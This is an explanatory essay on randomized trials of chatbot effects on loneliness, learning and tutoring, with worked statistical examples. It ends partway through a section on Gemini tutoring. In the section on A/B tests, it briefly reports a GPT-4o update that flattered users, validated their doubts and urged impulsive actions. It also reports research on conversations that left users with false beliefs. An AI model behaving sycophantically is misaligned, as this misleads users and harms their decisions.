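# Randomized trials of chatbot use and its effects on users' lives

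## What a randomized trial can show that usage figures cannot

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets which treatment. To test a chatbot, researchers might toss a coin for each volunteer to decide whether that person uses the chatbot for a month or goes without it. They then compare the two groups on an outcome measure, meaning a measure of people's lives outside the product, such as an exam score or a scale of depressive symptoms. Medicine has relied on this design for decades, but most trials of systems like ChatGPT date from 2023 or later.

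Companies that make chatbots can see how many people come back each day, how long they stay and which answers they rate well. A developer deciding whether to ship a new version, or a regulator deciding whether to worry about it, also needs to know whether people who use the chatbot every day are better off for doing so.

### Return visits and ratings

Usage metrics count things like messages, minutes, return visits and renewed subscriptions. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. It also says that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. Both remarks are reasonable, but they are in tension. Minutes could fall because people got what they came for sooner or because they gave up. They could rise because the tool saves someone an hour a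 day, because using it has become a habit, or because a student can no longer start an essay alone. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that its daily and weekly user counts keep reaching all-time highs, which is evidence of demand but doesn't show how the users are doing.

Users' ratings, like usage figures, may fail to show whether a chatbot is harming them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for those that might leave a user with false beliefs or in which a user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. They call this disempowerment potential, and found severe forms in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Anthropic adds in its summary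 of the work that ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the assistant's moral verdicts or sent messages it drafted, but that users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated their conversations favorably.

The size of these gaps is uncertain because people who rate conversations are not typical users and an AI model did the classifying. But whatever their size, someone who rates a chat as it ends cannot yet know how the advice will turn out.

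### Comparing heavy users with light users

Researchers can instead measure an outcome that matters, such as loneliness, and compare heavy chatbot users with light ones. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. A one-time survey like this cannot show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first.

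Following the same people over time is a stronger design. Folk and Dunn (2026) did this for 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26 to 30 percent reported using chatbots socially, for conversation, company or advice on life decisions. Participants rated how emotionally isolated they felt in a single question. People who felt more isolated tended to report more social chatbot use four months later, and people whose use had gone up tended to report more isolation four months after the increase.

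Only half of this pattern appeared on a broader measure of social connection. Feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict any loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests this is because a feeling of isolation can shift within months, while people's general sense of how connected they are changes slowly. That may well be right, but the result from the one-question measure may also be partly luck. The analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urge caution for that reason.

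Even if the result is solid, it has more than one possible explanation. Suppose a woman who is becoming depressed starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings in spring, and by summer she has stopped seeing her friends. The chatbot use came before the isolation, but the depression caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, such as breakups and relocations, and found that these did not precede a rise in chatbot use, but a slowly building depression or a fading friendship is not that kind of event.

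The same problem is worse in a study of Character.AI, a platform where users talk with invented characters. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier social use was associated with lower well-being, apparently because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. But this link is based on users' own reports of all three in the same follow-up survey. Use at the start of the year had no significant direct association with well-being at the end. When the team replaced later use with simulated figures for some point during the year, the association stayed negative but weakened as the figures gave more weight to use at the start. We therefore can't easily tell from these results whether the app keeps people at home and makes them unhappy, or whether unhappy people who stay at home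 turn to the app. The most intensive users and those with the highest well-being were also less likely to return for the follow-up. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this, but acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from traits they did not observe.

### What the coin toss does

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half are lonely. The lonely people score 6 on a ten-point loneliness scale and the others score 3. If 300 of the lonely people and 100 of the others take up a chatbot, we can compare the 400 users with the 600 non-users under different assumptions about the chatbot's effect.

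| True effect on each user | Users' average | Non-users' average | What a survey would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 | 4.0 | Users lonelier by 1.25 |
| Lowers loneliness by 0.5 | 4.75 | 4.0 | Users lonelier by 0.75 |
| Lowers loneliness by 1.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 | No difference |

If lonelier people use chatbots more, usage figures can make a chatbot look harmful when it helps somewhat, or useless when it helps a lot. Researchers can adjust for loneliness if they measured it beforehand, but not for factors they didn't think to ask about.

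If a coin flip decides who uses the chatbot, each group gets about 500 people, about 250 of them lonely, and both groups average 4.5 before anyone starts using it. If the chatbot group later averages 4.0 and the other group is still at 4.5, the chatbot caused the half-point difference, give or take some chance variation. Random assignment also spreads the recently divorced, the depressed and the naturally gloomy about evenly across the two groups, whether or not anyone measured those things, which no survey of users can do, however large it is.

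A control group is made up of people who do not get the treatment being tested. Without one, researchers could not tell a chatbot's effects from improvements that come with time alone. An active control group does another activity, which makes attention and expectations more similar between the groups. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing text-based word games. If the control group had done nothing, any benefit seen in the chatbot group might have come from the daily routine alone.

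People do not always follow their assignment. Suppose a chatbot lowers each user's loneliness score by 0.5, but only 400 of the 500 people assigned to it use it, and 50 of the 500 people in the control group use it too. The average score falls by 0.4 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, a difference of 0.35. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the difference between the groups as assigned, regardless of who used the chatbot. It understates the chatbot's effect on those who use it. Researchers report it anyway because excluding the 100 who never used the chatbot would leave a self-selected group, which is the problem randomization is meant to avoid.

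Researchers compare results across different scales using the effect size, which is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. In the invented population the SD is 1.5 points, so a half-point difference is an effect of 0.33 SD.

A confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. With 500 people in each group and everyone following their assignment, a measured drop of 0.5 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. With 35 in each group, the interval runs from a drop of 1.2 to a rise of 0.2, so the chatbot might help a great deal or do slight harm. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a true drop of 0.5, the smaller trial's power would be less than one in three, so failing to find an effect would be weak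 evidence that there is none. When a small trial does find an effect, the estimate is probably too high, because it usually has to exceed the true effect to reach statistical significance.

Attrition, the loss of participants before the final measurement, can undo the balance that random assignment creates. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, but 100 of the lonely people assigned to it get fed up and skip the last survey. The remaining 400 have an average loneliness score of about 4.1, against 4.5 in the control group, so the chatbot appears to have reduced loneliness.

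In a preregistered trial, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so that they cannot pick the most flattering outcome afterwards. Even if a chatbot has no effect, a trial that measures twenty independent outcomes has a 64 percent chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent threshold.

### Chatbot or none, old version or new, carrying on or stopping

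Chatbot trials are designed to answer different questions, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Guingrich and Graziano asked what effect a chatbot has compared with no chatbot. That is the natural question about a therapy app or a tutor, because somebody has to decide whether to offer it at all.

A developer with millions of existing users more often wants to compare two versions of its chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, either by text or with one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. They detected no significant effects of these assignments on loneliness or on the other social outcomes they measured. The trial compared ways of using a chatbot, so this result does not show that chatbots have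 no effect on loneliness.

Companies routinely run randomized comparisons, which they call A/B tests. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company launched the update and within days began to withdraw it, because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a fault in how users were assigned. The company had measured whether users liked the new model, and they did, but it had no measure of whether the model was good for them, and random assignment cannot make up for a missing measure.

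Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that trials which introduce people to AI can only inform us about new adopters. To study established users, researchers use deactivation experiments, in which they pay people to stop using AI for a set time. Stopping may not simply reverse the effect of starting, since users' habits and skills may have changed in between.

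No trial has kept a thousand people on an assigned companion chatbot for a year, so the 12-month surveys are still useful for finding possible slow effects to test.

### From Woebot to the trials of 2025 and 2026

Woebot was a text chatbot that delivered cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and correct distorted thinking. It followed a decision tree and gave replies its makers had scripted. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, recruited 70 young adults from a university community who reported symptoms of depression or anxiety. The researchers gave 34 of them Woebot for two weeks and sent the other 36 a link to a government e-book on depression in college students. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, the Woebot group ended at 11.1 and the e-book group at 13.7, an intention-to-treat effect of 0.44 SD.

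The groups did not differ on anxiety. Among those who finished, anxiety fell in both groups, so without the control group people would have credited Woebot with the drop. Woebot users were still clearly more satisfied, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.4, so a company's satisfaction scores are not enough to show benefit.

The depression result is weaker than it looks. Attrition was 31 percent in the e-book group and 9 percent in the Woebot group, so the analysis relied on statistical estimates of the missing scores. Fitzpatrick and colleagues calculated that 70 people gave them 80 percent power to detect an effect of 0.4 SD. A plain comparison of two groups that size has about half that power, and adjusting for starting scores raises it to 80 percent only if those scores predict the final ones very closely. They did not register the trial, they had no later follow-up, and their affiliations include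 Woebot Labs, which made the chatbot. Woebot has since been withdrawn from the market, according to *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a later trial in which people used it for eight weeks.

The first well-known experiment with ChatGPT, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), was about work. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as press releases and delicate emails. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and the other half for Overleaf, an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something. On the second task, the Overleaf group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, a difference of 0.75 SD. Graders who did not know which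 group a text came from marked the ChatGPT group's work 0.45 SD higher.

Noy and Zhang's trial was much more robust. They preregistered it and checked that uneven attrition, 11 percent with ChatGPT and 6 percent without, could not account for the result. About 80 percent of the treatment group used ChatGPT, as did 10 to 20 percent of the control group, so the intention-to-treat figures understate the effect of using it. The tasks may not represent real work, however, because they were short and self-contained and required neither knowledge of a particular workplace nor strict factual accuracy.

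Most people who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and those who worked on it longer did not get better grades. The experiment therefore measured what people could hand in with ChatGPT's help, not what they had learned or could do without it. Noy and Zhang used a usage figure as evidence of lasting value. Two months later, 42 percent of the treatment group reported using ChatGPT at work in the past week, against 27 percent of the control group. This shows that introducing people to ChatGPT had a lasting effect on their use of it, but it doesn't show whether they were doing better at their jobs.

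By 2025 researchers were running trials in which people had ordinary conversations over several weeks with chatbots that compose their own replies. These trials studied loneliness and dependence as well as symptoms and speed. But it had become harder to find control groups of people who didn't already use chatbots. In early 2023 only 32 percent of Noy and Zhang's participants had ever used ChatGPT. By 2026 more than a billion people were using language models and other generative AI, according to estimates Hedrih cites, and Zhao and colleagues had to block more than thirty assistants on participants' computers to observe life without one.

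## Mathematics practice with ChatGPT and the exam without it

Noy and Zhang measured the quality of texts written with ChatGPT's help. That measure may suit an employer who needs a press release, but the answer to an algebra exercise matters less than whether the student can solve the next problem. To test this, researchers have some participants practice with AI and others without it, then give everyone the same test without AI.

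Evidence of harm would be a lower test score in the group assigned to practice with AI than in the other group. A drop from practice to test doesn't show harm, because almost everyone does worse once help is taken away.

### Four lessons in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in the fall of 2023 with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. They reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The school assigns most students to classrooms at random, and the researchers assigned each classroom to one of three conditions. Their main analysis covers 839 students.

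Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had just practiced. Both the practice and exam counted toward their final grades. During practice, the 320 students in the control group had their textbook and notes but no computer. Another 242 had a laptop with GPT Base, a plain chat window to OpenAI's GPT-4. In hidden instructions, the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem and asked it to tutor the student and follow the student's requests. The remaining 277 used GPT Tutor, which looked the same. In its longer instructions, the researchers gave GPT-4 the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and told it to offer hints but never the full answer.

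During practice, the control group scored 28 out of 100 on average. The GPT Base group scored 14 points (48 percent) higher, and the GPT Tutor group scored 36 points (127 percent) higher. On the exam, the control group scored 32. The GPT Base group scored 5.4 points lower (17 percent, or about 0.19 SD), while the GPT Tutor group scored within half a point of the control group.

The 17 percent loss is an imprecise estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 30 percent. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for earlier grades, teachers and graders. Bastani and colleagues had preregistered a plain comparison of averages, which gave a loss of 3.5 points, or 11 percent. Every version of the analysis they report shows a loss for GPT Base, so the direction is more certain than the size. The laptops themselves can't explain the loss, since the GPT Tutor group had them too.

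The GPT Base group scored lower on the exams than the control group, but in a survey after each exam, they did not think they had done worse or learned less. The GPT Tutor group thought they had done better than the control group, but they had not. Experienced programmers have similarly overestimated how much AI speeds them up. Both AI groups were also willing to give up more exam time than the control group in exchange for AI help.

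### Copied answers

In one practice problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student in the control group had to work out that the given line has a slope of 2/3, remember that parallel lines have equal slopes, write an equation with that slope through the point and simplify it. The average score of 28 suggests that most attempts at such problems failed, but the student had at least practiced the steps. A student with GPT Base could paste in the question and copy out 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, which earned full marks for practice but left the student no better prepared for a similar problem on the exam.

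Judging by the chat logs, many students seem to have done this. In all four sessions, the most common opening messages to GPT Base were the text of the question or some form of "what is the answer". Another possible reason for the low exam scores is that GPT-4 taught students bad mathematics. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. It used a wrong method in 42 percent of its answers and made arithmetic errors in 8 percent.

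Students scored lower on practice problems where GPT-4 tended to use a wrong method, but the researchers found no clear sign that they did worse on the matching exam problems, as they should have if the wrong methods had misled them. GPT-4's arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although high-school students who were reading the solutions should have caught many of the slips. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying, and I see no better explanation for both the logs and the errors.

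GPT Tutor made copying difficult. If a student asked for the answer to the parallel-line problem, GPT-4 would typically ask what the student had done so far, and its instructions suggested starting with the slopes of parallel lines. Students sent more messages per problem to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base and spent 13 percent more time with it. By the fourth session, their most common first message was their own attempt at an answer.

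GPT Tutor nearly removed the harm. Students who used it scored more than twice as high in practice as students with a textbook, but about the same on the exam, so practice scores were a poor guide to learning even with the safeguards. We can't tell from the trial which safeguard mattered, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and gave more accurate help. Each exam came right after practice, so we also don't know how the three groups would have compared at the end of the semester.

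### University courses and fraction problems

Li, Liu and Ye tested a similar pair of chatbots on university students in *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (January 2026). According to *The Answer Machine*, a review of the trial by Humanitarians AI, 583 students in 12 analytics courses practiced with plain GPT-4, a guided version of it, or a search engine. Students with plain GPT-4 scored 7.1 points higher than the search-engine group in practice and 4.2 points lower on a paper exam.

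The guided version used the same model with about 200 words of instructions to break problems down, supply background and withhold the final answer. Students who practiced with it scored 9.2 points higher on the exam than the search-engine group, and the benefit remained in a test weeks later. This result is much better than GPT Tutor's, and the reason is unclear. Students who already knew the course material gained the most, so the approach may suit university students better than 15-year-olds seeing a topic for the second time.

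Li, Liu and Ye also found that students rated the guided version as more useful but used plain GPT-4 more often, by 12.9 percent. With the guided version, students spent longer on each problem and exchanged more messages. A developer who went by how often students used each version would therefore have chosen plain GPT-4, which lowered exam scores, while going by minutes or messages would have favored the guided version, which raised them.

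Students in both of these trials practiced material from their own courses. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect in sessions of about 15 minutes with 1,222 people recruited online. It also examined whether people who get used to quick answers give up sooner.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, with the solutions already loaded, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57 percent of these, compared with 73 percent for the control group. The AI group also skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent for the control group. Since wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues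 treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. In the control group, this removed most of the people who couldn't do fractions, but in the AI group such people could pass by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of 163 people in the control group but only 6 of 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore had more weak students going into the final problems, regardless of any effect of AI.

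Liu and colleagues recognized this and ran a second experiment with 667 people, using a short test before the practice to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions those people had already seen, and removed it at the same point. The gap in solved problems shrank to 71 versus 77 percent, or 0.19 SD. The gap in skipping shrank to 10 versus 7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They report that both effects appeared again in a third experiment, with 201 people and reading-comprehension questions.

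I think the second experiment gives the best estimate for fractions. It suggests that people perform slightly worse unaided after a few minutes of AI help. The evidence that they became less persistent is weaker. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and someone who skips a fraction problem just after losing a helpful tool may be briefly annoyed but still as willing to work hard at something that matters to them.

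### A trial in which AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. In spring 2025 they brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States into supervised computer labs. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had a short introductory reading and could search the web. Half were also allowed to use AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on their screens. About two-thirds of the students in that half used it.

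Everyone then took a five-question test without any help. The control group got 56 percent right and the AI group got 7.2 percentage points more, an intention-to-treat effect of 0.28 SD. A week later, the students took an unannounced ten-question test and wrote another essay, both without help. The AI group still scored 3.9 points higher on the test, or 0.21 SD, and graders who didn't know who had used AI rated its essays 0.24 SD higher.

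This was a careful trial with a registered plan and very little attrition, and it used an off-the-shelf chatbot of the kind students use. Nearly all the students in both groups used most of the 35 minutes, so the AI group's greater learning did not come from studying longer. The AI group spent a smaller share of the time writing and a larger share reading and searching.

Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, for example by looking things up. The effect falls from 0.28 to 0.15 SD when Contractor and Reyes exclude everyone who admitted breaking the rules, and to 0.24 SD when they exclude those whom proctors caught. Excluding students can itself introduce bias. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, so it is the better measure.

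The result of the second test is also less certain. The 95 percent interval for the one-week effect runs from just below zero to about 0.44 SD, and the interval for the essays also includes zero. Contractor and Reyes estimated the one-week gain at 5.1 percentage points in their July draft and 3.9 in October. The immediate effect has barely changed, from 0.25 SD in the March draft to 0.27 and then 0.28. I think AI access probably helped these students learn and the gain probably lasted a week, but its exact size is too uncertain to rely on much.

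This result is not a fluke among student trials. Contractor and Reyes collected 24 estimates from 14 other randomized trials with unaided tests and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The GPT Base result from Turkey is the most negative of the 24. The collection omits some negative results because it covers only students and only trials that compared AI with no AI, which excludes the fraction experiments and trials of people at work. Li, Liu and Ye's trial is also missing. The collection mixes plain chatbots with specially designed tutors. Still, the Turkish trial alone gives too negative a picture.

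| Trial | Model | What people practiced | What the control group had | Plain chatbot group on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | School mathematics | Textbook and notes | 17 percent lower |
| Li, Liu and Ye | GPT-4 | Analytics problems | Search engine | 4.2 points lower |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-5 | Fractions | Solutions to three earlier problems | 0.19 SD lower |
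| Contractor and Reyes | GPT-4o | A new topic and an essay | Web search and Wikipedia | 0.28 SD higher, and 0.21 SD higher after a week |

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

The best-supported explanation is that people used the chatbots differently. In Turkey, students mostly asked for answers. In the second fraction experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had used GPT-5 mainly to get answers, and 27 percent mainly for hints or clarification. At Middlebury, by contrast, 61 percent of those who used ChatGPT only had it explain things or comment on their work, according to chat logs, while 9 percent only had it do the work for them and 27 percent did both.

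Within each trial, people who asked for explanations also did better afterwards. In the fraction experiment, people who asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted much better essays than the control group, but they had lost that advantage a week later when they wrote alone.

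Programmers show a similar pattern. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) describes an Anthropic trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. As Contractor and Reyes summarize it, those with the assistant scored substantially worse on an unaided test. In that group, developers who asked for explanations of the generated code did better than those who delegated the work or kept asking the assistant to fix errors. Liu and colleagues note that the sample was small.

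But in all of these comparisons, people chose how to use the AI, which is the problem that randomization is supposed to solve. The students who asked for explanations may have been keener ones who would have done well anyway. In the fraction experiment, the people in the AI group who never used GPT-5 solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent in the control group. GPT-5 can't have caused that, so the people in these subgroups must have differed in other ways. The Middlebury subgroup that only had ChatGPT do the work had only about six students.

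Better evidence comes from six randomized experiments found by Contractor and Reyes, including the comparison of GPT Tutor with GPT Base. Researchers steered some learners away from copying by withholding answers, giving written advice or requiring notes, and compared them with others who used the same AI freely. In four of the six, the steered group scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on a later test. In one of the other two, programming students learned no more from a tutor that withheld solutions than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, students learning Esperanto pasted in fewer questions after receiving advice on using ChatGPT to learn, but their exam scores did not improve.

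How people use a chatbot affects what they learn from it, at least in some settings. Makers of school tutoring products are relying on this, as is OpenAI with its study mode. Differences in use may well explain why the results from Middlebury and Turkey differed, but that doesn't explain why the Middlebury students asked for explanations.

### Task, time and rewards

One possible reason is that the tasks differed. In a mathematics exercise, finding the answer is the practice, so a student who copies it gets no practice. At Middlebury, students could use ChatGPT to write an essay, but the test asked about facts and ideas. A student who let ChatGPT write half the essay could spend the time saved reading about gene editing, and so do better on the test.

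I find this plausible, but it is a guess, because no trial has randomly assigned people to either a mathematics task or an essay with the same chatbot. Mathematics can't be the full explanation either. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, learners who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, against 2 percent for those without help. The hints were ready-made, and learners had no chatbot to ask for answers.

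Time may matter as well. The Middlebury students were in a lab with little else to do, so those who saved time on writing had no reason to leave early. At home, a student who finishes homework in ten minutes can do something else. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes cite, the loss in exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest, while those who took as long as other students scored just as well. The students weren't randomly assigned to be fast or slow, so this is only suggestive. Contractor and Reyes say their result does not mean that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

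It is harder to tell whether rewards explain the difference between the trials. In Turkey, practice scores counted toward grades, which gave students a reason to copy. Middlebury students also had a reason to copy, because they earned one prize lottery ticket for each correct test answer and one for each point on their essay, which graders scored out of ten. In the first session, a good essay was worth more tickets than a perfect score on the five-question test that followed, yet most AI users still asked for explanations. If rewards explain the difference, it must be because the two groups differed in how much they cared about learning for its own sake, which neither trial measured directly.

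In a simple mathematical model by Contractor and Reyes, the effect of AI on learning depends on whether it helps the student read or writes the essay. The student divides effort between reading and writing. Both produce knowledge, and writing also produces an essay that earns a reward. Each extra bit of effort is more tiring than the last, and the student puts more effort into whichever activity is more rewarding. AI can make reading more productive by explaining things, but it can also write the essay, which removes the reward for the student's own writing.

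This simplified version uses invented numbers. Effort lowers the student's utility by half its square, so the student puts in as much effort as one unit of it is worth. Without AI, each unit of reading or writing produces one unit of knowledge, and each unit of writing also earns an essay reward of 1. A student who values a unit of knowledge at 1 puts 1 unit of effort into reading and 2 into writing, and learns 3 units. Suppose AI explanations increase the knowledge gained per unit of reading by half. The other column is for a student who values knowledge only a quarter as much.

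| | Knowledge gained if the student values it at 1 | If the student values it at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| AI explains, student writes | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| AI explains and writes the essay | 3.3 | 0.8 |

The first student learns more with AI than without it, even after having it write the essay. The second loses almost half of what they would have learned, because the essay was their main reason for working. The same chatbot can therefore have opposite effects in two schools. The model doesn't show that this happened in Turkey and at Middlebury, but it is a reason for future trials to measure how much students care about the subject before they start.

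Some other differences between the trials seem less important. A weak control group can't explain Middlebury's good result, because the control groups there and in Li, Liu and Ye's trial could both search the web, yet the two trials disagree. Experience with AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people. More than 80 percent of Middlebury students already used AI, but plain GPT-4 lowered exam scores in Li, Liu and Ye's trial even though those students also rated themselves as very familiar with chatbots.

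### Better models

Developers have since replaced all the models in the table with stronger ones. A model that can reliably solve school mathematics will raise practice scores by more than GPT-4 did and make them even less informative about the student. It is harder to predict whether it will do more or less harm to learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pools many studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, but the comparison it discusses is between two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

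In the Turkish data, Bastani and colleagues estimate that for practice problems GPT-4 always solved correctly, GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor did, and lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A more accurate chatbot might therefore do somewhat less damage. It would probably still do some, because the GPT-5 assistant in the fraction experiments had the correct solutions from the start, and people who practiced with it still did worse once they no longer had it.

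## AI tutors in schools and the trials run with their makers

GPT Tutor, which nearly removed the harm in the Turkish experiment, was a set of instructions that researchers wrote for one school. Google has since added a similar feature, Guided Learning, to its chatbot Gemini, and OpenAI has added study mode to ChatGPT. Both features coach students through a problem instead of giving them the answer. Google, OpenAI, the World Bank and several universities have run randomized trials with students.

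### Gemini in half the mathematics lessons

The most detailed company report is Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Fab AI, which works on technology for the children who learn least, led the evaluation. The trial ran from October to December 2025 in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, and enrolled 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8.

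In the Gemini classes, teachers were to use Guided Learning in two of the four weekly mathematics periods, for a total of 90 minutes a week over eight weeks. The teacher first explained the aim of the lesson. Students then worked in pairs on one tablet or computer, starting with a message the teacher had written. One student typed while the other took notes and helped think, and they swapped roles the next time. The lesson ended with a class discussion and a summary. The control classes had ordinary mathematics lessons in all four periods. Their teachers had the same day of training, and many teachers taught classes in both groups.

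An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests given at the start and end of the trial and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. On the final test, the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the control classes (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). A gain of that size would move the median student to about the 60th percentile.

The Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind. The 0.258 figure adjusts for that gap and is based on the 1,423 students who took both tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. Adjusting for earlier scores is good practice, so the higher figure is the better estimate, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming.

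Google's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), makes the result sound much more impressive by describing it as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress within eight weeks. That range seems to come from a World Bank benchmark, by which students in poorer countries typically gain 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a school year. Dividing the estimated effect of 0.258 SD by those gains gives 1.7 and 1.2 years. Dividing the two ends of the confidence interval by the same gains gives anything from an eighth of a year to more than three years.

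Ghahramani also gives a figure of 1.8 to 2.5 years for students whose classes met the target of 12 hours with Gemini. This figure comes from an estimate of 0.38 SD, which is based on the assumption that the whole difference between the groups came from the 69 percent of students who reached 12 hours. That would mean a student who had 11 hours gained nothing from them, which is hard to believe, so 0.38 is probably too high.

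### Forty-eight classrooms

The researchers randomized whole classes rather than individual students. Within each school and grade, they assigned about half of the classes to use Gemini, which gave 24 Gemini classes and 24 control classes.

This matters because classmates share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores resemble one another. If everyone in a class always got the same score, testing a second student would add no information, and the trial would have 48 observations, one per class, regardless of class size.

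Statisticians describe the resemblance with ρ (rho), the share of the total variation in scores that lies between classes. Suppose scores have a variance of σ². Each score then has a class part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over a class of m students shrinks only the individual part, so the variance of the class average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

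The average of m unrelated students would have a variance of σ²/m. The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is therefore how many times larger the variance is when a trial assigns groups instead of individuals.

With 40 students per class and a ρ of 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.15 = 6.85. Dividing 1,763 by 6.85 gives 257, so the trial would be as informative as one that assigned about 257 students individually. Doubling the number of classes would double that effective sample size, while doubling the class size to 80 would only raise each class's contribution from the equivalent of 5.8 students to 6.2.

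Those values are only an example. The trial's registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Mathematics* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), assumes 30 students per class and a ρ of 0.07 after adjusting for other information about the students. That gives a design effect of about 3, so the 1,423 students would count as about 470. The registration gives the trial 80 percent power to detect an effect of 0.257 SD, which is almost exactly the effect the trial found.

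The estimate was less precise than Google and Fab AI had planned. Its standard error was 0.115 SD, about the same as in a simple comparison of 300 individually assigned students. They took the grouping into account, so their confidence interval is not too narrow. But at that precision, only estimates above about 0.23 SD reach statistical significance, so the trial would have overestimated any smaller effect that it detected.

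### Why stronger students gained most

Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most from Gemini. Google and Fab AI estimated that a student who began one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who began one SD below average gained about 0.05 SD.

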